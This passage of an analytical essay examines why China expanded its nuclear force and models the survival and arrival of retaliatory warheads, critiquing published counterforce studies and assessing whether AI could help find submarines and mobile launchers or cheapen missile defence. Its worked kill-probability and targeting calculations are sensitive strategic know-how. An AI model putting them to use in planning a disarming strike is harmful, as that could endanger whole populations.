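Many researchers think China expanded because it feared that the United States could destroy or intercept its old force. Zhang argues that Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and set the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. China had sized its old force to hit Soviet cities, but the United States was further away and had much better sensors, more accurate weapons and missile defences. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American advances could push China to build a larger force or adopt launch on warning. China has since enlarged its force and appears to be preparing for launch on warning.

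The United States did little to reassure China. Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe how Chinese experts distrusted the United States when it would not say whether it accepted that China could retaliate against it. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study of texts published between 2017 and 2022, found many Chinese authors arguing that the military balance that had allowed China to keep a small deterrent was becoming fragile.

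China's new silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which makes it much harder for the United States to disarm China without starting an all-out nuclear war. That may help explain why a government worried about a first strike would build fixed silos. The silos also suit a force that intends to fire before the attacking warheads land.

A second explanation is great-power ambition. The USCC's *China’s Nuclear Forces* (2021), a report by a US congressional commission, connects the expansion with President Xi Jinping's aim of making China a leading military power. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, also puts politics ahead of technical calculations about survival. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view: Chinese leaders believed that apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted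 to make the United States less confident in its overall dominance. If so, no particular number of surviving warheads would satisfy them, because they want to change how the United States behaves towards China in general.

This is hard to test because, as Zhao notes, many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. The writers CNA studied may have been guessing too. The warhead numbers do not yet suggest that China is trying to match the United States, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half of the current American stockpile.

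Taiwan gives China a more specific reason to worry about American power. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, argues that China wants to prevent the United States from using nuclear superiority to coerce it in a crisis over the island. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan 2023) adds that conventional and nuclear dangers have become hard to separate. Chinese strategists fear that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war, or attack Chinese nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

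Taiwan also affects V in Gallois's inequality. In the 1980s the United States had almost nothing to gain from disarming China, so V was close to zero. In a war over Taiwan it might hope to save an ally's territory, its own fleet and its position in Asia, so V would be far higher. Meanwhile, better American sensors and defences were lowering p. China faced both changes, either of which could make a previously adequate force inadequate.

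Fear that its nuclear force would not survive an attack best explains why China built the silos and early-warning satellites, and the prospect of a war over Taiwan explains why that fear became urgent. Ambition probably affected the scale of the buildup, but the evidence for it is weaker. The Pentagon claims that China is probably developing nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. If so, concern about survival would be a harder explanation to sustain, since a state that only wants to threaten cities in retaliation has little use for such weapons. China's own explanation also deserves some suspicion, because any government would rather describe its weapons as a response to someone else's.

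### What giving up the small force implies

Money made the expansion of China's nuclear force possible, but the change of opponent seems to have decided when it happened. China became the world's second-largest economy in 2010 and still had only about 290 warheads in 2019. It had also stopped producing nuclear material in the 1980s, when it was much poorer but felt safer. This timing does not quite fit the view that China kept a minimum force only because it was poor, and that no government would choose one if it could afford more.

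China's choice still counts against the idea that an attacker's doubt is enough to deter it. Chinese leaders had relied on that doubt for longer than anyone and knew the weaknesses of their force better than any foreign analyst. When they faced an opponent with better sensors, better defences and a plausible reason to strike, they built hundreds of silos instead of continuing to rely on doubt. They did so even though the United States had not shown that it could destroy every Chinese weapon. This suggests that a defender can lose confidence in a small force well before an attacker becomes confident that a first strike would work.

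China's expansion does not prove that 290 warheads would have failed to deter. A rich state has good reason to buy more weapons than it needs, because wasting money on extra ones is less serious than having too few and perhaps losing the country. The expansion is therefore better evidence of how much risk Chinese leaders were willing to run than of how much risk would have stopped an American president.

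## How many weapons survive and arrive

China's leaders responded to a more capable opponent by building hundreds of launchers. A simple model shows why that helps, and why Britain and France, with most of their warheads on a few submarines, can't easily do the same. It covers survival and arrival, two of the three steps in p, and assumes that the defender's leader fires every surviving weapon. Its probabilities are illustrative because no government publishes the real ones.

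### Survivors among separate launchers

Suppose the defender has N launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has the same probability, q, of destroying each of them before it fires. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so that destroying one launcher makes the attacker neither more nor less likely to destroy the next. The expected number of survivors is then N(1 − q). The chance that nothing survives is q multiplied by itself N times, or q to the power N. For 100 launchers:

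| q | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is less than one in a hundred. To be 90 per cent sure of destroying them all, it has to cut its failure rate from one launcher in 20 to one in 1,000. A smaller force is easier to destroy completely: against 20 launchers, the same 95 per cent chance per launcher gives the attacker a 36 per cent chance of destroying every one.

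For most of the Cold War, q for missiles in silos was far below any of these values. *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021) estimates that the Soviet Union's missiles could destroy at most about 20 per cent of America's Minuteman silos in the 1970s, and that it could not hope to destroy more than half until the 1980s.

Analysts calculate q for a silo from the accuracy, power and reliability of the attacking warheads. Let R be the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo, and let CEP (circular error probable) be the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the warheads land. The chance that a working warhead lands close enough is

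1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

If a warhead typically misses by 200 metres and can destroy a silo from up to 200 metres away, it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Halving the typical miss to 100 metres raises the chance to 94 per cent. If only 80 per cent of the attacker's missiles work, one warhead at that accuracy has a 75 per cent chance, two from separate missiles have a 94 per cent chance, and four have a 99.6 per cent chance. Gallois's estimate that an attacker needed 10 to 20 missiles to be 90 per cent sure of destroying a silo implies that each missile had only an 11 to 21 per cent chance.

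The formula applies only when the attacker knows the target's position. For a truck or a submarine, q depends mainly on whether the attacker can find it, and AI could raise q most by helping with that search.

### Forty warheads in one submarine

If a single submarine carries 40 warheads, about as many as a British one carries on patrol, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking it before it fires, the expected number of surviving warheads is two. But the warheads survive or are lost together, so there is a 95 per cent chance that none survive and a 5 per cent chance that all 40 do.

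| Force, with q at 95% for each launcher or boat | Expected surviving warheads | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trucks with one warhead each | 2 | 13% |
| 1 submarine with 40 warheads | 2 | 95% |
| 2 submarines with 20 warheads each | 2 | 90% |
| 2 submarines with 40 warheads each | 4 | 90% |

At this value of q, a second boat lowers the chance of losing everything only from 95 to 90 per cent, even if the attacker has to find each boat separately.

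The comparison is unfair to submarines in one respect, because states put warheads on them to get a much lower q than a truck has. If the attacker has a 13 per cent chance of finding a submarine, that one boat is as likely as 40 of these trucks to leave the defender with something to fire. If the chance is lower, the boat is the better choice. Concentrating warheads on submarines is therefore reasonable while they are very hard to find, but it becomes a serious weakness if they become easier to find.

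### Getting past the defences

Let d be the probability that the attacker's defences stop a warhead that has survived and been fired. The expected number of warheads that arrive is N(1 − q)(1 − d), where N now counts warheads.

If the submarine survives and d is 90 per cent, an average of four of its 40 warheads arrive, and the chance that at least one arrives is 98.5 per cent. Such a defence would save many cities, but the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed depends almost entirely on sinking the submarine before it fires.

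The chance that at least one warhead survives and arrives is 5 per cent for the single submarine and 18 per cent for the 40 trucks. But the submarine has about a 2 per cent chance of landing five or more warheads, while the trucks have less than one chance in 500,000. An attacker should therefore fear the trucks more if it cannot tolerate a single explosion, but the submarine more if it would accept a few.

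Turning the formula round gives the force a defender needs. For five expected arrivals, N has to be 5 divided by (1 − q)(1 − d):

| q | d | Warheads needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | No defences | 100 |
| 99% | No defences | 500 |
| 95% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 5,000 |

Britain's 120 available warheads would meet only the lowest of these requirements. China's 620 would meet the second, and no state could meet the last, since even Russia has only about 4,400. The requirements are also based on average arrivals, and the actual number would often be lower. When q is 95 per cent and there are no defences, a state would need about 180 separate launchers, instead of 100, to be 95 per cent confident that at least five warheads arrive.

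The model treats d as fixed, but real defences have a limited number of interceptors, so the share of warheads they stop depends on how many arrive at once. In 2016, Glaser and Fetter counted 44 American interceptors that could engage Chinese intercontinental missiles, and assumed that each had a 30 per cent chance of destroying its target. Against 10 warheads, the United States could fire four interceptors at each and stop about three-quarters of them. Against 20, it could fire two at each and stop about half. Against 100, it could engage only 44 and would stop about 13.

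Defences therefore work best after a first strike. If an attacker destroys 90 of 100 missiles on the ground, those 44 interceptors cut the remaining 10 to between two and three. Without the first strike, 87 of the 100 would get past the interceptors.

### Linked failures

The calculations so far assume that the attacker has to solve a separate problem for each launcher. But a sensor that can find one submarine of a given type might find all the others, and a spy who steals a list of hiding places knows all of them. Failures that share a cause can greatly change the odds even when the average number of survivors stays the same.

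Each of these three cases starts with 100 launchers and leaves about five survivors on average.

| Case | Chance that none survives | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: q is 95% for every launcher | 0.6% | A few survivors |
| A 10% chance that the attacker knows every location and destroys them all; otherwise q is about 94% | 10% | Usually a few survivors, sometimes none |
| A 95% chance that the attacker's tracking network works and q is 99.9%; a 5% chance that jamming defeats it and all 100 survive | 86% | Usually none, occasionally all |

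In the last case, the attacker will probably escape retaliation, but it has a one-in-twenty chance of facing the defender's entire force. A shared weakness on the attacker's side can therefore save all of the defender's weapons, and one on the defender's side can lose them all.

Such links matter most to small forces because they usually have few kinds of weapon. Suppose a state has three submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds all three one time in 1,000. If one sensor finds either every boat or none, the attacker finds all three one time in ten, and the second and third boats add nothing to the chance that some warheads survive. A breakthrough in detecting submarines would be a disaster for the United States too, but it would still have its 400 missiles in silos. Britain has no other nuclear weapons,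 and France has only those carried by its aircraft.

The weapons also share a weakness in that they all depend on orders to fire. If only one leader can give the order, an attacker can disable every surviving weapon by killing that leader or cutting communications. Glaser and Fetter write that a state can get round this by moving its leaders and their radios to hidden or mobile posts, giving commanders advance authority to fire, or launching on warning. Advance authority makes an unauthorised launch more likely, and launching on warning makes a launch on a false alarm more likely.

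Hiding the leaders may help less than it seems. In an exchange of letters about Glaser and Fetter's work (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long point out that the sensors that track mobile missiles could also track mobile command posts, so one improvement in tracking could threaten both. They also doubt that an authoritarian government would give up central control. The Soviet Union required at least three members of its high command to authorise a launch and two generals to produce parts of the code. Rules like these guard against a rogue officer, but they give an attacker more people whose death could stop retaliation.

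A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as China mostly does, has to move the warheads by road or rail before it can fire. Glaser and Fetter suggest that an attacker could block many launchers at once by destroying a few tunnels or bridges.

### Lieber and Press's strike on Russia

The best-known published model of a disarming strike combined almost all of these weaknesses. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, Lieber and Press (2006) used standard unclassified formulas to simulate an American surprise attack on Russia. They assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets, and the fastest to the forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned every target at least one warhead from a submarine or a stealthy cruise missile, to give Russia almost no warning.

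Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American nuclear attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, missile submarine and intercontinental missile. They wrote that it would still have worked if American weapons had been 20 per cent less accurate than they assumed, or only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos had been 50 per cent harder. A longer academic version, *The End of MAD?* (2006), concluded that the United States was close to being able to disarm both Russia and China.

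The attack used 2,890 weapons against 799 targets, about 3.6 for each. An attacker needs a q above 99.9 per cent to have an even chance of destroying all 799 targets, if they are independent. The claim about 70 per cent reliability therefore looks optimistic. If each weapon fails 30 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, 3.6 weapons per target leave about ten targets that no working weapon reaches. Some of those might not be launchers, and nearby explosions might destroy others, but it is hard to see how the attacker could be confident of destroying every launcher.

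The assumptions about where the Russian weapons were mattered more. Russia's missile submarines had made about two patrols a year since 2000, compared with 60 in 1990, so Lieber and Press assumed that all nine submarines were in port. They also assumed that the mobile missiles were in their garrisons. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), James Wirtz objected that these assumptions largely determined the result. He wrote that assuming Russia's forces were unprepared, and America's were fully prepared without anyone noticing, gave the same outcome as assuming Russia had no nuclear weapons.

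Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, made a similar criticism in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006). He argued that very little was known about how often the mobile missiles left their garrisons, and that some evidence suggested up to a quarter were meant to be in the field in peacetime. He also thought the gap in Russia's radar coverage was smaller than Lieber and Press believed, and that missiles fired through it could reach only some of the targets. Above all, he expected any attack to follow a period of tension, during which Russia would disperse its forces.

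In the model above, much depends on the patrols. Suppose Russia had just one regiment of nine mobile missiles in the field. If the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of destroying each missile, it would destroy all nine about one time in 500. Even if that chance were 90 per cent, at least one missile would survive more often than not. A small error about the patrols could therefore make a strike fail, however accurate the American warheads were.

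Lieber and Press answered Podvig in the comments beneath his article. They had interviewed specialists who believed that Russia sometimes had no mobile missiles on patrol, and they noted that a draft paper by Podvig also modelled an attack with most of them in garrison. They said American planners could make up for the shortfall in surprise by sending stealth bombers and cruise missiles against western Russia. They agreed that an attack without warning was implausible and that Russia could make its forces safer in a crisis. But they could not imagine a crisis between Russia and the United States serious enough to lead to nuclear threats, and they worried more about China. They wrote that if China dispersed or fuelled its missiles in a crisis, this might look like the start of an attack and tempt Washington to strike first.

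Their concession about surprise greatly narrows the finding, because a state would probably consider a disarming strike only in a severe crisis, when the other side would have had reason to put its submarines to sea. *One Hundred Nuclear Wars* (2011) tested different assumptions by simulating many nuclear exchanges between the United States and Russia, each with different random results. Both sides had smaller forces, kept off alert, and some missiles would take hours to make ready while others would take days or weeks. Enough weapons survived to deter, provided that the number of interceptors was limited.

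Russia in 2006 is also a poor guide to Russia today. Eight Russian missile submarines took part in a single exercise in May 2026.

In 2006, China was a much easier target than Russia. Lieber and Press counted 18 Chinese intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions, unfuelled and without their warheads, and judged that a strike could succeed even if China was on alert. China would have had to build nearly 1,000 decoy silos to make an attack as difficult as one on Russia.

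### Glaser and Fetter's strike on China

Ten years later, Glaser and Fetter modelled an attack on a Chinese force that had begun to include mobile missiles. They agreed that China's silos, of which there were about 20, were vulnerable. If the United States had identified all of them, an attack had a 55 to 95 per cent chance of leaving no usable missile in them, and at least a 90 per cent chance of leaving no more than one. If the failures are independent, these figures imply a q of roughly 97.0 to 99.7 per cent for each silo. Even with only 20 targets, then, raising q by less than three percentage points raises the chance of leaving no usable missile from 55 to 95 per cent.

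The attack would have taken just 10 Trident missiles or 40 Minutemen. If the United States could also detect which missiles had failed and quickly send replacements, the chance that no targeted weapon survived rose to at least 90 per cent.

Glaser and Fetter reached the opposite conclusion about China's 25 or so truck-mounted DF-31A missiles, which could reach American cities. They expected all 25 to survive and 20 to launch successfully. If the United States fired two interceptors at each and China used no countermeasures, about 10 warheads would arrive. With decoys and attacks on American radars, China could get most of the 20 through. They gave China's submarines little weight because the boats were noisy and had to travel almost two weeks to come within range of the continental United States.

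This result depends mostly on the assumption that all 25 trucks survive, much as Lieber and Press's result depended on empty oceans. For the trucks to survive, China must disperse them early in a crisis, hide them well, launch from unprepared sites, and keep its command system working. Glaser and Fetter say the American strike would be much more effective if any of these failed. An attacker that could find the trucks could destroy them with about 25 weapons if they stood still, or 100 to 300 if they were moving along roads. The number of missiles that survive, from hardly any to all 25, therefore depends largely on whether the attacker can find the trucks.

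RAND's estimates show how much readiness matters. For 2017, RAND expected 15 to 27 Chinese warheads to survive an American strike if China was on low alert and 41 to 72 if it was on high alert. For 2003, it expected 6 to survive on low alert and 15 on high alert. In 2006, Lieber and Press thought that a strike could succeed even against an alerted China. The forces changed too little in three years to explain the difference, so the two models must have differed in what they counted or assumed. In Wu's model, Chinese retaliation was far from assured in 2000 and 2010, which is closer to Lieber and Press's result.

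### Finding a truck and hitting it in time

Green and Long criticized Glaser and Fetter for considering China's countermeasures but not how the United States could respond to them. China could build decoys, but the United States could combine several kinds of sensor to tell a decoy from a real launcher. Tunnels would hide trucks, but would also trap them if American intelligence had found the exits. Green and Long also argued that surviving the opening hours of a war was not enough. Crews have to refuel, rest and report to headquarters, and each radio message or journey gives the attacker another chance to find them.

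Giving each truck-mounted launcher a daily risk of destruction adds time to the model. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each day of finding and destroying a given launcher, 95 per cent of the launchers survive the first day but only about 21 per cent survive a month. A force that looks secure against a surprise attack could lose most of its launchers during a long conventional war, before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

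In the same exchange of letters, Glaser and Fetter replied that finding a truck is much less useful if the truck can move before the warhead lands. They imagined a launcher that could cross the flat Gobi Desert at 65 kilometres an hour in any direction. During the 30-minute flight of an American missile, the launcher could reach any point in an area of 3,300 square kilometres. All 1,490 American missile warheads together could blanket only 25,000 to 60,000 square kilometres, enough to destroy 8 to 20 such launchers.

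The calculation is a strong argument against bombarding whole areas, but it assumes a vehicle that China had not built and a 30-minute delay. The area to be bombarded grows with the square of the delay, so if the missiles arrived in 15 minutes, the same force could destroy about 30 to 72 launchers. If the attacker could track each truck and steer warheads towards it in flight, the area would hardly matter. Glaser and Fetter doubted that the United States would accept in-flight steering, because an enemy might jam or take over the signals. They also thought that China could afford hundreds of jammers for every missile, and could put identical jammers on the missiles so that the missiles looked like decoys.

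Lieber and Press broadened their argument in 2017. Lieber summarizes *The New Era of Counterforce* as arguing that better accuracy has undercut hardening and a revolution in remote sensing has undercut concealment. The point about accuracy follows from the formula for silos, in which halving the typical miss can almost double q. The effect of sensing is harder to quantify. Lieber and Press also allowed that rich countries could keep their forces survivable at considerable cost and effort.

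China has since paid for a larger force. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its deployed arsenal to double from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years, so the force data in both earlier models are out of date. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has an 83 per cent chance of destroying all of the 18 missiles that Lieber and Press counted in 2006. Against the 475 intercontinental land launchers that China has now, its chance would be below 1 per cent, even with each launcher just as easy to destroy, if every launcher held a missile and the failures were independent.

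Britain and France would find it far more expensive to add hundreds of separate launchers, so they depend on keeping q low for a few submarines. The most direct technical objection to the 2017 argument also concerns submarines. In a letter in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The earlier models do not settle the matter. Lieber and Press modelled Russia's submarines in port, and Glaser and Fetter studied noisy Chinese ones, so neither estimated the chance of finding a quiet submarine on patrol, which is the value of q that matters most to Britain and France.

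## What AI could change in finding and stopping weapons

A lead in AI could help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, raising q, the chance of destroying each weapon before it fires. It could also raise d, the chance that defences stop a surviving warhead. Cheaper military production would help raise both, because many of the sensors and interceptors an attacker would want already exist in some form but cost too much to buy in the necessary numbers.

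*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed public case that this could happen soon. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, engineering and office work behind missiles and satellites, and cut their cost by about 90 per cent. A state with a large lead could then build several huge systems at once while its rival still paid the old prices. Pimpale's longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that this would take two to five years after a state gained a sufficient lead, and that only the United States or China could attempt it.

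AI is probably advancing faster than Pimpale forecast. He wrote that models could reliably do software tasks that take a person an hour, and expected them to manage tasks of several days in the early 2030s. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the best public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Pimpale's forecasts about oceans, factories and test ranges are more doubtful.

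### Finding submarines

To disarm a submarine force, an attacker has to find every boat at sea, distinguish it from everything else in the water, and track it until a weapon arrives. Seawater blocks nearly all radio and radar waves, so navies mostly listen for submarines. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that the distance at which submarines can hear each other seems to be shrinking despite better sonar, and that they are quiet enough to collide occasionally. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine ran into each other in the Atlantic.

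Active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo, can find even a silent submarine. But it gives away the searcher's position, and Pimpale puts its range at only about 50 to 100 kilometres. A sensor with a range of 50 kilometres covers about 7,900 square kilometres, while American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres. Watching 20 million square kilometres at once would take about 2,500 of these sensors, or about 64,000 if their range was 10 kilometres.

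AI could make each sensor more useful by picking out faint sounds and combining data from many sources. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy and Lockheed Martin tested sonar software of this kind during a large Pacific exercise in summer 2026. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes the software as rapidly retrainable, which would help crews adapt to new kinds of submarine. However, finding a submarine in an exercise is much easier than finding a missile submarine that could be anywhere in an ocean.

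*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the main technologies that might expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. It finds that only one, using AI to process passive sonar data, could improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks submarines that are now hard to find are highly unlikely to come under threat in the coming decades.

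Better software may not be enough to find submarines, partly because of false alarms. Suppose a network checks 100,000 patches of ocean, and each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of mistaking a whale, a wreck or a fishing boat for a submarine. Each sweep then produces about 100 false contacts, along with any real submarines it detects, at most one of which is the British boat on patrol. Software can reduce the number of false contacts by requiring stronger evidence, but it then misses more real submarines. Stefanick argues that ocean noise limits how far any algorithm can reduce this trade-off, and that the defender can worsen it with jamming and decoys.

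Pimpale relies more on satellites. In his shorter article, he writes that a dense network of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines at scale, but in his longer one he concedes that no single sensor would be decisive. Radar cannot detect a submarine through the water, though it might detect the wake the submarine leaves on the surface. This works best when the submarine is shallow or fast, and missile submarines on patrol are usually deep and slow.

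Pimpale's claim about lasers is also optimistic. He says they can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and that China is developing a system that would reach 500 metres. Even if the water removed only 3 per cent of the light per metre, about five millionths of it would survive the round trip to 200 metres, and less than a ten-trillionth would survive the round trip to 500 metres. Pimpale acknowledges that lasers do not work through cloud or sea ice. An attacker could wait for a clear day, but would have to find the submarine again if clouds returned before the attacker was ready to strike.

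Underwater drones could avoid much of the search for submarines by waiting outside a naval base and following each one as it left. This is probably the most serious danger to Britain and France, because each has a single submarine base and usually sends out one boat at a time. The United States could in principle follow submarines this way with its attack submarines, but it has only about 50 of them. Hoover Institution's *Submarines* reports that around 40 of these should be deployable, but that maintenance problems severely reduce the number that are. Drones would be cheaper, and better AI would let them operate with less human guidance.

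A drone following a missile submarine would need enough power to keep up with it for weeks, and a way to report the submarine's position without being detected. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, said that physics limits such a drone's range, speed and communication. He said the United States had no major operational programme for large underwater drones. The US Orca drone is about five years late. China paraded two very large models in September 2025, but Jones said there was no real way to know whether they worked.

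Jones and David Victor argue more broadly in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the seas far from transparent. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that physics sharply limits AI-run networks of connected underwater devices, so stealth will matter more than connectivity.

Other researchers expect detection to overcome submarines' ability to hide. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, suggests that the task of protecting submarines from future sensors "may be insuperable". Asia Times reports David Stupples's forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also reports claims in Chinese articles that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Two analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, replied that such a system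 would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the submarines it was hunting.

In the mid-1980s the United States could locate much of the Soviet missile submarine fleet, which gives some support to those who expect submarines to become vulnerable. Pimpale quotes the commander of the US Pacific fleet as saying he knew exactly where the Soviet boats were. However, those boats were fairly noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters that the United States was monitoring. British and French boats are much quieter.

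The evidence against Pimpale's date is strong for sensors that people already understand, but weaker for what AI might discover, because Sanchez and Stefanick could examine only technologies they knew about.

### Tracking mobile launchers

Trucks are much easier to find than submarines. An attacker needs satellites that pass often enough to follow each truck, software that can distinguish a missile launcher from other heavy vehicles, and a weapon that arrives before the truck has moved too far. Pimpale writes that commercial radar satellites can already image moving truck-sized objects through cloud and at night, but they pass over a given area only about once every 30 minutes. If a satellite passed every five minutes, the area that Glaser and Fetter's fast desert launcher could reach between passes would shrink from 3,300 square kilometres to about 92.

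The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a network for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. AI would mainly help by sorting through the images, because surveillance already produces more data than human analysts can handle. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. There are also many photographs for training such software to recognize China's launchers, because China parades them through Beijing.

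The obstacles are mostly simple. Mountains block a radar's view of deep valleys, and fine metal netting over a road can hide what is underneath. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, cited Thomas MacDonald's research on netting and decoy trucks. They stressed that a defender would not need AI as good as the attacker's to use these measures.

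Pimpale agrees that a defender could put up netting and deploy decoys within months. He argues that the attacker would then develop other sensors and the defender would have to build longer and better-sealed tunnels, eventually turning a cheap force that could drive anywhere into an expensive one confined to a few known places. These are real drawbacks, but China already has many tunnels and has shown it is willing to build on a very large scale.

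Pimpale's forecast is most convincing for this route, because it requires no new physics and depends least on an AI lead. A state with enough money could build the satellites with current technology, and China could build some of the defences without AI.

### Intercepting the survivors

Pimpale gives each of America's 44 long-range interceptors a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, compared with the 30 per cent that Glaser and Fetter assumed. If a British submarine fired 40 warheads without decoys, these interceptors would stop about 23, and about 17 would get through.

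Firing four interceptors at each of 40 warheads would take 160 interceptors and let through fewer than two warheads on average, if the interceptors failed independently. At $70 million for each interceptor, an official figure from 2011, and $21 million for each silo, this would cost about $15 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford this even without AI.

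Decoys make the task much harder. In space a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead, and the defence may have to shoot at both. If each of the 40 warheads came with ten convincing decoys, taking four shots at every object would require 1,760 interceptors and cost about $160 billion. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that machine learning could help tell warheads from decoys but would need reliable data on what an enemy's decoys looked like. The enemy would have good reason to hide this information or falsify it by behaving differently in tests. Pimpale suggests using lasers to push the objects slightly, since a light decoy would move more than a warhead. American researchers studied the idea in the 1980s, but the United States never deployed such a system.

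An AI lead could also help an attacker delay retaliation by disrupting the enemy's command systems. But nuclear states protect these systems heavily, and British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side pays for an additional weapon with what the other side pays to stop it. Pimpale gives the example of a nuclear missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, a state that fears a first strike can add missiles and force the attacker to spend ten times as much to stop them, so the attacker cannot win the arms race unless it is more than ten times as rich. But if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and a missile still costs $1 million, the attacker can stop each new missile for a tenth of what the weaker state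 paid for it.

The prices are only illustrative, and the example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. A modern submarine-launched missile costs tens of millions of dollars and carries several warheads. Using Pimpale's estimates and assuming no decoys, the table shows the cost of taking four shots at each of five warheads, roughly the number a French missile carries.

| Interceptor | Cost of each | Cost of 20 shots |
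|---|---|---|
| Current American type, each in its own silo | $91 million | $1.8 billion |
| Pimpale's future price, each in its own silo | $24 million | $480 million |
| Pimpale's future price, without the cost of silos | $3 million | $60 million |

The ratio now greatly favours the retaliating state. AI-assisted design would help the attacker, but the ratio would come close to even only if the attacker also avoided most of the cost of silos, which depends on concrete and manual labour. Pimpale expects a future interceptor to carry tens of small "kill vehicles" that each aim at a different object. One interceptor might then be enough for all five warheads, which would reverse the ratio, at least until the retaliating state added decoys.

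Pimpale also proposes interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles just after launch, before they released their warheads and decoys. Most of these interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. He supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors, and that stopping ten fired together from the same place would take 100,000. He estimates that the larger system would cost roughly $20 billion, or $2 billion for each of the ten missiles. Even at his very low prices, stopping an extra missile from the same submarine would cost the attacker far more than firing it would cost the defender.

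That ratio would not necessarily protect a small force, because a submarine has a fixed number of missile tubes, 16 on British and French boats. If the cost of defense kept rising at the same rate, stopping all 16 missiles would cost $32 billion, which a superpower could afford. The ratio shows which side would win a long arms race, but a state with four submarines may be unable to take part in one.

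Pimpale's $20 billion estimate is probably far too low. He assumes that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost $100, compared with about $1,600 now. At the present price, launching 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $160 billion. He also assumes that each interceptor will cost $100,000, but the 1988 estimate he starts from is equivalent to $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. Building them at that price would add $90 billion to $150 billion. His estimate also covers building and launching the system only once, although satellites in low orbits need regular replacement.

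Estimates for America's planned Golden Dome defence are much higher. The Congressional Budget Office put its cost at up to $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to Novelly's *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (2026). The Pentagon's figure is $185 billion, though Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Says Golden Dome Costs $185 Billion* (2026) says the two are not directly comparable. Winter-Levy mentioned $3.5 trillion for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Cheaper rockets alone would not close the gap, since analysts quoted in Albon's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) think interceptors account for most of the cost.

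### From faster research to cheaper weapons

Pimpale supports his forecast of a tenfold fall in costs with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Of their spending, 28 to 48 per cent went to research and development, 21 or 22 per cent to sales, legal and administrative work, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent to producing and launching rockets.

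These figures do not by themselves support a tenfold fall in costs. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut their production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale responds that suppliers' prices also include a lot of engineering work. His example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such savings could add up along the supply chain, but some of the price pays for physical testing, and a military that skipped the tests would have less reason to trust its interceptors.

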